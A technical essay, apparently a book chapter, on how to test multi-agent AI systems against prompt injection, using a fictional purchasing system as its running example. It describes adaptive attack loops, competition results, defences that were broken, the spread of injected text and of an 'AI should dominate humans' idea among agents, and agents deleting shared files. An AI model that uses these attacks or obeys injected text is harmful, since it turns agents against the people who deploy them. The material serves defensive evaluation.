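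The successor defined a breach more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that hid it. In one example, a planted email makes an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user sees nothing wrong. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

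Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks also often failed when rerun on the same model, which is a good reason to repeat every finding before reporting it.

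The attackers' skill varied widely. The most widely applicable template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person submitted all 63 versions of it. If a company hires five testers, its results will depend heavily on whether one of them is that skilled.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance, because the test conditions favoured the attacker. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any additional filters. An attacker who can try again is more likely to succeed. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200).

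*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, argues that differences between models can help users choose which to deploy. That seems reasonable for large differences, such as between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants in both competitions attacked one agent at a time, though, so the results can help the purchasing company choose a model for its mail reader but don't show what happens after a false account number enters the shared memory.

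Gray Swan had run five more rounds of the successor by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also announced a three-week bounty for attacks on agent software that companies sell. Reflection, which co-sponsors the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Human attackers may no longer be the hardest test, however. In a comparison by OpenAI, an automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

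### Estimating what the attackers missed

A red-teaming exercise produces a list of failures, and the system's owner will want to know how many it missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the equivalent for software, in which a second team searches before anyone fixes what the first team found.

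Suppose team A finds 12 failures in the purchasing system and team B, working independently, finds 10. Four failures are on both lists. Team B therefore found a third of team A's failures (4 of 12). If it found a third of all failures, its 10 imply a total of 30. In general, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the teams found and *m* is the number in common,

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 12 × 10/4 = 30

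Together the teams have found 18 different failures (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 40 with three failures in common and 24 with five, so the evaluator needs a clear rule for when two findings are the same. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for *fuzzing* (feeding a program many random inputs), partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. The same problem arises with agents, since two differently worded emails may exploit the same weakness. A sensible rule is to count two findings as one if the same repair would stop both.

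The paper's other objection is that the two searches are not independent, and this matters for human teams as well. Some failures are easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. That makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Suppose the purchasing system really has 128 failures, 8 easy and 120 hard. Team A finds 6 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones, and team B finds 5 of each. If each team's finds are random within each group, the expected overlap is

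(6 × 5)/8 + (6 × 5)/120 = 3.75 + 0.25 = 4

One team would still report 12 failures and the other 10, with 4 in common, so the formula would still give a total of 30. But the teams would have missed 110 failures instead of 12.

More generally, let *a* be the chance that team A finds a particular failure and *b* the chance that team B does. The formula then gives roughly

*N* × *āb̄*/(*āb̄* + cov(*a*, *b*))

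where *ā* and *b̄* are the averages over all failures, and the covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is positive when the failures that are easier for one team are also easier for the other. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. It is usually positive, because teams read the same papers and try the same well-known attacks first. It can be negative if the teams specialise. If one team attacks by email and the other through web pages, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. Giving both teams the same access and instructions avoids this, but any failure that the instructions steer both teams away from will be missing from the estimate as well.

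If the teams have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. A corrected version, due to Chapman and used in *Context Engineering* (2026), avoids this:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

The corrected formula gives 27.6 for the two teams above, but it can't make up for missing information. In the example in *Context Engineering*, one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 errors, so the formula gives a total of 12. That would mean no errors remain, but there is no evidence for that when only one reviewer found anything.

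More teams help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. A company that can't afford four teams could instead plant some weaknesses and see what share the attackers find, a method that *Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions. If they find 6 of 10 planted weaknesses, they have probably found at most about 60% of the real ones, because people tend to plant weaknesses that are easier to find than the ones they overlooked.

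The number of remaining failures is also different from the chance of encountering one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates that chance by dividing the number of failures that testers saw exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 ordinary orders produced three failures that each occurred once, the chance that the next order reveals a new failure is about 0.3%. On average, this method overestimates the chance. Like the bound for a clean record, the estimate holds only while future orders resemble the test orders, so it does not cover a fraudster's emails.

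## Testing with automated attackers that adapt

A fraudster whose first email fails can rewrite it and try again. Similarly, an *adaptive attacker*, human or automated, changes the attack after seeing how the system responds. Many security tests instead use a fixed list of past attacks. A good score shows that the system resists the attacks on the list, but it is weak evidence about new ones, because developers can train a model on published attacks and because nobody designed those attacks for the system being tested.

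Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much this matters. The team, from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, collected malicious instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. They tested these on seven agents, one agent at a time, in 1,024 tasks. If the original wording failed, a program rewrote it based on the agent's response and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows results for four of the seven agents.

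| Model | Tasks where the original wording worked | Tasks where any of up to 64 attempts worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% |

The fixed test also ranked the models wrongly. A company that relied on it would have preferred GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 5, although the adaptive attacker broke GPT-5.5 on twice as many tasks.

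### The attack loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop. In simplified form, the attacker does the following:

1. Propose an attack, such as an email to the purchasing system.
2. Run the system on it and record what happens.
3. Score the result by how close it came to the attacker's goal.
4. Revise the attack, using the scores and responses so far.
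5. Repeat from step 2 until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Three common ways of revising the attack differ in what they need.

| Method | How it revises | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A model reads the earlier attempts and responses, then writes a new attack | The system's visible responses | Model calls for every new attack |
| Evolutionary search | A program keeps the best attacks and alters or combines them | A graded score, to rank attacks that failed | Many runs of the system |
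| Reinforcement learning | Training changes the attacking model so that it writes successful attacks more often | A success signal, and an attacking model that the evaluator can train | Training before the test |

None of these methods requires access to the target's internal workings. A fourth does, because it uses the target model's parameters to calculate changes to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for language models. It can also require many queries. One well-known version uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise about 20 tokens.

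The methods overlap in practice. Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the changes. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for agents and tests it against an evolutionary attacker that receives a description of the defence and 200 runs per case.

An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning can't start learning until some of its attacks succeed. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) deals with this by training the attacker on easier targets first. Training makes the costs of different attackers hard to compare, and *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a competing attacker, notes that the training cost in *Climbing the Hill* is unreported.

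The attacker's results also depend on what it learns from earlier attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026) normally gave its attacker only the total number of successes. When the attacker could also see which user tasks each attack had worked on, the attacker's success rate on a set of travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. More information did not always help. After learning how a defence worked, the attacker focused on getting past it and wrote instructions that the agent was less likely to follow.

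### Published defences, tested twice

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the loop to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

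Two of the defences make the user's request clearer to the model. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The attacker still succeeded 71% of the time against the best of four detectors, which are programs that try to recognise malicious text.

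Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. The attack search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full details of it. Evaluators should therefore give the automated attacker full details of the defence, since a real attacker might find them out.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not what resources that takes, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. On a subset of the scenarios, human attackers succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time, but the human figure combines the efforts of more than 500 people. OpenAI's later comparison, mentioned above, favoured the automated attacker.

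When a defence survives a test, the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the attacker was. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for an automated attacker with a budget of $25 and five queries per case. An attack with a 1% chance of success per query would fail in 95% of cases when limited to five queries (0.99^5), so the result rules out little beyond easy attacks. The paper states the budget alongside the result, so readers can see this limitation.

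### A swarm against the models of 2026

By autumn 2026, a fixed set of human attacks from the Gray Swan competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The paper says human red-teaming may be close to its limit, but replaying old attacks doesn't show what the same people could do against the new models.

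Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger automated attacker, a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attacks, and could make a total of 320 attempts per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, a single target agent had an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the swarm had to make the target do something unrelated, such as recording invented health data. A program counted an attack as successful only if the target used the intended tool with almost exactly the intended inputs.

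The attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash or on Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

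If Google had used only the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 attempts, it would have reported that Argon resisted every attack. An evaluator should use the strongest attacking model available and repeat the test when a stronger one appears, even if the system being tested hasn't changed.

The percentages probably overstate the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers switched off Google's defences around its models. They also chose mostly harmless goals, because they were testing whether a model follows strangers' instructions, not whether it recognises harm. A model that records false health data on request might still refuse to send money. In a separate test with Google's defences on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the defences, because the attacker, budget and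 tasks also changed.

### Attacks in several steps

An attacker can also split a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a library of 1,986 short attacks covering 349 simulated environments. A planning model chose one attack at a time and saved information for later use, such as a customer number from one environment that would work in another. It gave priority to attacks that were likely to do damage, that used information it already had, or that opened up a new environment. When an attack failed, it went back and tried another route.

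Each of the 12 target agents ran on one model. The share of attack steps that succeeded ranged from 24% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% against Qwen3-235B. According to the paper's summary, over 68% of "long-chain exploits" got past the defences, but the paper's success rate counts single steps, so it doesn't show how often a whole chain reached its goal. The paper's breakdown by type of risk gives an average of 48% for Sonnet 4.5, twice the overall figure.

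Lu and colleagues also report that longer chains did disproportionately more harm. Average severity rose from about 1.5 for one step to more than 10 for five. If severity adds up over the steps, as it does in the paper's overall score, five unconnected successes would reach about 7.5. The five-step group also excludes chains that failed before the fifth step, because the researchers cut those back to their longest successful part. They could test what the connections contributed by running the same five attacks without letting the planner carry information between them.

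None of the adaptive tests described in this section attacked several interacting agents. Kurakin and colleagues used a multi-agent system to attack a target that was not itself multi-agent. DREAM tests whether one agent can keep environments separate, though its planner could presumably be adapted to attack a group of agents.

### Success as a function of attempts

The earlier calculation for human attackers assumed that attempts are independent. On that assumption, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and a 95% chance in 300. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its mail reader blocks 99% of attacks even though a fraudster who sent 300 emails would almost certainly get through.

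Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than this calculation predicts, while one facing some scenarios that are much harder than others does worse. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, and the attacker will have broken only 1% of the scenarios whether they make one attempt at each scenario or 300.

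If all 64 attempts in Chen and colleagues' tests had been independent and as likely to succeed as the original wording, the attacker would have broken GPT-5.5 on 27% of tasks and Sonnet 5 on 73%. It actually broke GPT-5.5 on 65% and Sonnet 5 on 31%, so that estimate was too low for GPT-5.5 and too high for Sonnet 5.

Attackers can also reuse what they learn in one scenario in the next. Kurakin and colleagues gave their swarm an initially empty library of attack strategies. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the swarm broke 65% of scenarios in 150 attempts when the library stayed empty, and 95% when it could save and reuse strategies that had worked. It is unclear from the paper which model was attacking, but the figures match those for Argon. A fraudster who learns something by attacking one company may find it easier to attack others that use the same agents.

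An evaluator should therefore report success as a curve against the attacker's budget, to show whether more attempts would have found more successful attacks. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, the share of scenarios broken against Argon rose from 13% at 150 attempts to 34% at 320. If each attempt had kept the same chance of success, the share would have reached only 26%, so there is no sign of diminishing returns. AutoDojo's overall success rate rose more slowly, from 26.0% after two rounds of revision to 30.8% after twelve. Success on the banking tasks levelled off by the sixth round, but most of the gains on the travel tasks came later, so an evaluator who stopped at six would have underestimated the risk mainly for travel.

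The number of attempts is a poor basis for comparing attackers because attempts differ in cost. According to AutoPI, 100 of its attempts can cost less than 10 of a rival's, so it also compares attackers at equal cost. The definition of an attempt matters too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines Success@N as the share of cases in which at least one of *N* separate searches succeeds, and each search can contain many queries.

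### Automated judges

A human can't read every response in a test with tens of thousands of attempts, so many evaluators use another model to judge whether each attack worked. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own output. Bousetouane, whose company develops evaluation software, also points out that using a single judge hides disagreement.

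Adaptive testing makes these errors worse because the loop stops at the first reported success. Suppose no attack ever works, but the judge wrongly reports success on 1% of attempts. With up to 300 attempts per scenario, the evaluator would record about 95% of scenarios as broken. False successes may come even sooner, because the attacker revises its attacks towards whatever scores well and can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of breaking the system. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

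A judge can also miss real successes, and then the attacker abandons an approach that works. Checking only the reported successes will not reveal this, so someone should also read a random sample of the reported failures.

*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, the judge and the model that altered the attacks. Three other models also rated the highest-scoring attacks as successful. This is some evidence that those attacks really worked, but it doesn't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.

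For the purchasing system, the evaluator can avoid a judge by scoring attacks from the simulated bank's records, as described earlier.

### Many versions of one weakness

An automated attacker can produce hundreds of successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness. Kurakin and colleagues write that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce attacks with little variety. The rule suggested for human teams counts two findings as one if the same repair would stop both, so 500 successful attack emails might count as a single finding.

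NAAMSE tries to avoid this by switching between altering a strong attack, looking for similar ones and jumping to a different part of its collection. In a ten-round test against one agent, the full method's attacks averaged 80 out of 100 for severity, compared with 55 when the program could only alter attacks and 43 when it could only search the collection. These figures are weak evidence that combining the methods helps, because Pai and colleagues report only one run of each and the altering-only run began with a much weaker result (47, against 80 for the others). The search-only run also found an attack that scored 100, so it would have been enough for an evaluator who needed to find one serious failure.

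Chen and colleagues' attacker keeps an archive of its attempts, grouped by strategy and by what each attempt still needed to succeed. It favours groups that have come close to succeeding or that it has rarely tried, and it periodically returns to the original attack. An evaluator could use similar groups to report how many different strategies worked.

### Refusals and blocked work

The attacking model may refuse to write attacks. If the evaluator records these refusals as failed attacks, the target will look safer than it is. The evaluator should count refusals separately and include in the curve only the attacks that the system received. Using several attacking models, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the results depend less on any one model's willingness to write attacks. Using harmless goals, like those in Kurakin and colleagues' test, probably also reduces refusals.

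Models can also refuse to act as detectors. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 whether web pages contained malicious instructions, it declined to answer for 25 to 30% of them. It wrongly flagged 7 to 9% of the harmless pages it assessed, but this rate rises to 20 to 24% if refusals count as alarms.

A defence can get a perfect security score by blocking everything. Pai and colleagues therefore score agents on harmless requests as well as attacks. Higher scores mean worse failures. An agent that always refused scored 4.5 on attacks but 79.9 on harmless requests. Another common measure is the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes, with and without an attack under way.

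Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most of the traffic is legitimate. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model in Chen and colleagues' detection test, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. If it did the same with the purchasing system's mail, and each of the 10,000 monthly orders involved one email, it would hold up about 1,400 legitimate orders a month. Perplexity's own small detector, trained for the task, wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4%, depending on the page format, which would still hold up 140 to 740 orders a month.

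Evaluators also need to test the agent itself, even if they have tested a detector. In 74% of cases where a model followed a malicious instruction during a task, the same model had classified the page as an attack when asked separately.

### Attacking the whole purchasing system

The same loop can attack the four purchasing agents together. The attacker writes emails and web pages, and the evaluator scores each attempt by the simulated bank's records. Every attempt must include a later order from the affected supplier, because a false account number in the memory does no harm until the payer uses it.

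Chen and colleagues restored the test environment before each attempt, which makes attempts comparable. A real fraudster can't restore the system, so a failed email might leave a note in the shared memory that helps the next one, or it might alert someone. The evaluator should therefore run a second series without restoring the memory and plot the results as a separate curve.

A test as large as Kurakin and colleagues' would take up to 32,000 runs (100 scenarios with 320 attempts each). Wang and Mannby paid roughly two cents per trial, and at that rate the runs would cost about $600. Running four agents through a complete order would cost more, and the attacker's model calls would be extra. If the company can't afford 320 attempts per scenario, it could test fewer scenarios and keep the number of attempts for each, since an attacker that stops after 20 may find nothing even in a weak system.

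## Testing how manipulated content spreads between agents

A fraudster who emails the purchasing company reaches only the mail reader, which can't pay anyone. To do damage, the email has to affect the payer. Three mechanisms can make this happen, and an attack may use more than one.

- In *spread*, one agent's output carries the manipulation to the next, as when the mail reader repeats a false claim in its summary.
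- In *combination*, fragments that are harmless singly become harmful when an agent joins them.
- In *borrowed authority*, an agent with few rights gets one with more rights to act.

### The first experiments on spread

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs about pictures. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents picked an image from their albums and sent it with a question to a partner, which added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents were likely to pick it and to produce a harmful sentence they had chosen in advance. In the largest run, almost all the agents were producing the sentence after 27 to 31 rounds.

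The paper's summary describes an attacker who plants the image in a single agent. The researchers started the 256-agent runs this way, but in the million-agent run they planted the image in 1,024 agents to save computing time. According to their equation, starting from one agent would have added at least 14 rounds.

In that equation, *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, *β* is the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question, and *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round:

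d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The first term counts new carriers. It is halved because only half the agents ask questions in each round. The second term counts carriers that recover. While the image is rare, a carrier infects about *β*/2 agents per round and keeps the image for 1/*γ* rounds, so it infects *β*/(2*γ*) agents in total. Spread dies out if that number is one or less, which means

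*β* ≤ 2*γ*

When *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, each early carrier infects four others and 75% of agents end up as carriers. If *γ* rises to 0.4, the image disappears.

Gu and colleagues could speed up recovery by shrinking the albums, because each new image pushes out the oldest. In one version of the attack, 78% of agents with ten-image albums produced the sentence in round 16, compared with 54% of agents with two-image albums. But even with two images, the share passed 90% by about round 23. The researchers left open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

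In some of their failed attacks, the image kept spreading, but the agents stopped producing the exact sentence. An evaluator who counted only harmful outputs would have considered the attack contained, even though most agents still held the image.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that malicious instructions can also spread between agents as plain text. They hid instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages, including one to copy all the hidden text into the agent's output. In a chain of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, one agent read the document and the others planned, summarised or edited. When agents saw only part of the message history, a comparison attack that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying attack got further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history.

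Lee and Tiwari also placed 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs. The infectious text spread from one agent to the whole town in about five turns with ten agents and about eleven with fifty. The spread depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the infectious text 1.9 out of 10, and it stopped spreading after three turns. When the text also asked for a high rating, it got a 10 and spread through the whole town. A test without the memory system would have missed this effect.

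Low spread does not always mean that a model resisted the attack. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it had usually ignored them, but GPT-3.5 more often made a mistake or did nothing. The evaluator should read the failed runs, because an attack that failed because the agents were not capable enough to carry it out may succeed once the company upgrades its models.

### Spread among the models of 2026

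In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. They used an automated search to find wording that spread well, then gave it to one agent in a six-agent team assigned to write software. They counted an agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. This matters for the choice of test content, because a fraudulent message about payment terms looks more like a harmless idea than an openly harmful one. A system that blocks only openly harmful ideas may still pass on the fraud.

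In a second set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in their files. The researchers followed some ideas through ten such meetings, or hops. They also tested written requests for an action, such as deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the idea of AI dominance, was about as susceptible to these requests as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

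A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions, almost completely prevented infection. It still worked when the researchers used the search to look for wording that would overcome it, and the warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Agents with work to do also spread the text less, mainly because they got distracted and didn't pass it on. In a local copy of a social network for agents, the search that had worked in direct conversations failed, and only a hybrid method had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash.

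Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson takes the study to show that the risk is easy to mitigate at present, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really spread. I find this caveat persuasive because the agents on OpenAI's improvised message board had a practical reason to pass on what they learned, whereas a coding agent gains nothing from promoting whales.

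Before adding such a warning to the purchasing system, the evaluator should also check that it doesn't make agents ignore true reports from other agents, the drawback of distrust that Anthropic pointed out.

### How topology and memory change reach

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two topologies in the coding team. In one, the infected agent could message every other agent, while in the other it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the second topology, because the idea usually failed to spread from the intermediate agent to the others.

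But the search had optimised that wording for direct contact. When the researchers ran a new search on two-hop chains, some of the resulting texts spread through ten hops with their message mostly intact. The longer path may therefore have looked safer partly because the attack was designed for a shorter one. Testers should run automated attack searches on the topology that the company will deploy.

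Where an agent stores the text also affects how often it spreads. The agents in the chain could edit a file of standing instructions that the software added to their prompt at the start of every session. Of the infected agents, 88% saved the text there, and they infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rest saved it in ordinary files and infected the next agent only 17% of the time. When they failed to, it was usually because they never mentioned the text.

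If each infected agent meets three others, these rates give 1.65 new infections per infected agent in the first case (3 × 0.55), so the infection spreads, and 0.51 in the second (3 × 0.17), so it dies out. Making the standing instructions read-only might therefore stop the spread, but the evaluator should test this directly, because the agents chose where to save the text, and those that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced by it.

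The text can also change as agents pass it on. In one chain, an argument for American dominance turned after several hops into a note that agents depend on Linux servers, and the note spread just as well. Searching for the original wording would miss such altered versions, but counting everything that agents pass on would overstate the harm.

False beliefs may spread differently from the altered image, which could infect an agent in a single contact. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that as social pressure grows, an agent's chance of adopting a belief follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. Beliefs also spread further on clustered networks, in which an agent's contacts talk to one another, presumably because the agent hears the same claim from several of them. The evaluator can test for this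 effect by having one, then two, then three colleagues repeat a false claim to the planner. If two colleagues are much more than twice as persuasive as one, single-message tests will underestimate the risk.

### Fragments that are harmless alone

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a two-part attack on systems where a coordinating agent splits a user's request and sends the pieces to specialist agents. The attacker puts an innocent-looking key phrase in the request and tampers with the hidden instructions of one specialist, an agent that might come from another company. The attack works only if the piece with the key phrase reaches that specialist.

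The researchers ran every combination of the two parts. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack worked on GPT-5-mini.

| Parts present | Key phrase does not affect routing | Key phrase strongly affects routing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Key phrase only | 3% | 5% |
| Tampered instructions only | 2% | 3% |
| Both | 22% | 73% |

The result is convincing because the researchers also tested each part of the attack alone. Testing only both parts together could not have ruled out that the tampered instructions caused the whole effect. In one case, they did cause much of it. With the small model Mistral-7B in a chain of agents, the attack worked in every run with both parts but also in half the runs with the tampered instructions alone, although the paper describes such false activations as near zero. Testing the specialist agent with the tampered instructions by itself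 would have revealed the problem.

The 73% figure also depends on an artificial router, a formula in which the researchers set how strongly the key phrase steered a request towards the compromised specialist. A real router might respond less strongly to the phrase. An attack counted as successful if the specialist printed a harmless marker word, so the study doesn't show that the same agents would have stolen data or money.

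Arif and colleagues split the attack success rate into the chance that the key phrase reaches the specialist and the chance that the attack then works. They report that the product of the two closely matches the measured rate. That match is almost guaranteed by definition, so it is weak evidence for their model, but the split helps show why attacks fail. If most fail because the router happens to send the request elsewhere, a change to the router could make them succeed.

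In the purchasing system, a supplier might email that quotes marked "R" need no delivery check, while a web page shows a cheap quote marked "R". Neither the email nor the mark has any effect alone, but if the planner combines the two, the company pays for goods that never arrive. The evaluator should run the system with neither the email nor the marked quote, with each alone, and with both.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Twenty documents make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it makes sense to start with fragments that reach the same agent. Filters that inspect one message at a time are a poor substitute for this testing. The filters Arif and colleagues tried caught some simple versions of the attack but far fewer optimised ones.

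### Borrowed authority

The agents that can make payments or delete data are often not the ones that read messages from outsiders. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider's text passes through benign specialist agents to a privileged tool. This is often called *control-flow hijacking*, because the text changes which agent acts next or what it is told to do. One agent reads the text and reports what it found, the coordinator acts on the report, and the last agent follows the coordinator's instructions. Each exchange can be valid, but the origin of the request gets lost along the way, so the last agent treats an outsider's request as if it came from within the system.

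Lee and Tiwari tested whether a malicious document could cause a group of agents to steal data. The agent that read the document could not open the customer database, the agent that could open it could not send data out, and a third agent could write and run code. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the first agent was compromised, the second fetched the data and the third wrote code to send it away. In longer chains with a shared message history, a simple attack did about 8% better than one that copied itself, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task that it could get wrong. Evaluators should therefore test simple attacks as well as elaborate ones.

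Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it. On their own, the labels reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Even when a label correctly names the planner, the payer can't tell from it where the planner got the request. The labels stopped every attack when combined with a second defence that marked text from agents with a special symbol. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand, and they note that automated ones might do better.

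The evaluator can test for borrowed authority by giving the payer the same request in two forms, as an email from a stranger and as a message from the planner. Suppose the payer complies with the email 5 times out of 100 and with the planner's message 60 times out of 100. The difference comes from the sender's position, and a test that used only the stranger's email would have missed it. The evaluator should also list every right that an outsider's text could reach through other agents, which for the mail reader includes payment.

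An agent can also act through a later agent that has permissions it lacks. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent read-only access and instructions that led it to favor deleting a folder. The agent left a note in its memory. In a later session, an agent with normal instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete files read the note and deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy of its operating guides.

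Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, such a handover succeeded in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the harmful goal, and in 18% when they described only its values. The explicit instructions sometimes included hints that the goal should carry over to later sessions, so the 58% figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen unprompted.

### A calculation for the purchasing system

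Suppose a fraudster emails the false claim that a supplier now requires payment before delivery. The claim can reach the payer through three handoffs: mail reader to researcher, researcher to planner, and planner to payer. If each handoff passes it on with probability 0.5, it arrives in

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases

The figures are invented, but 0.5 is not extreme for an unprotected system. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain, the two storage rates average about 50% per meeting.

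The mail reader also writes the claim to the shared memory, which the payer can read. Suppose the claim reaches the payer this way with probability 0.3, independently of the messages. It fails to arrive by either route with probability 0.875 × 0.7 = 0.6125, so it arrives in

1 − 0.6125 ≈ 39% of cases

Three kinds of measurement would supply these numbers.

| Number | How to measure it |
|---|---|
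| Each handoff (0.5) | Save outputs in which the sending agent repeated the claim, give them to the next agent with the memory clean, and count how often it repeats the claim too |
| Memory (0.3) | Leave the false entry in the memory, send the payer clean messages, and count how often it takes up the claim |
| Both routes together (39%) | Run the whole system with nothing removed |

The full run is necessary because the two routes may not be independent. If their separate rates stay the same, the combined rate must lie between 30%, if every claim that arrives by message also arrives through the memory, and 42.5%, if none does. A result clearly above 42.5% would mean the routes reinforce each other, for example because the payer rejects a claim it sees once but accepts one it sees twice.

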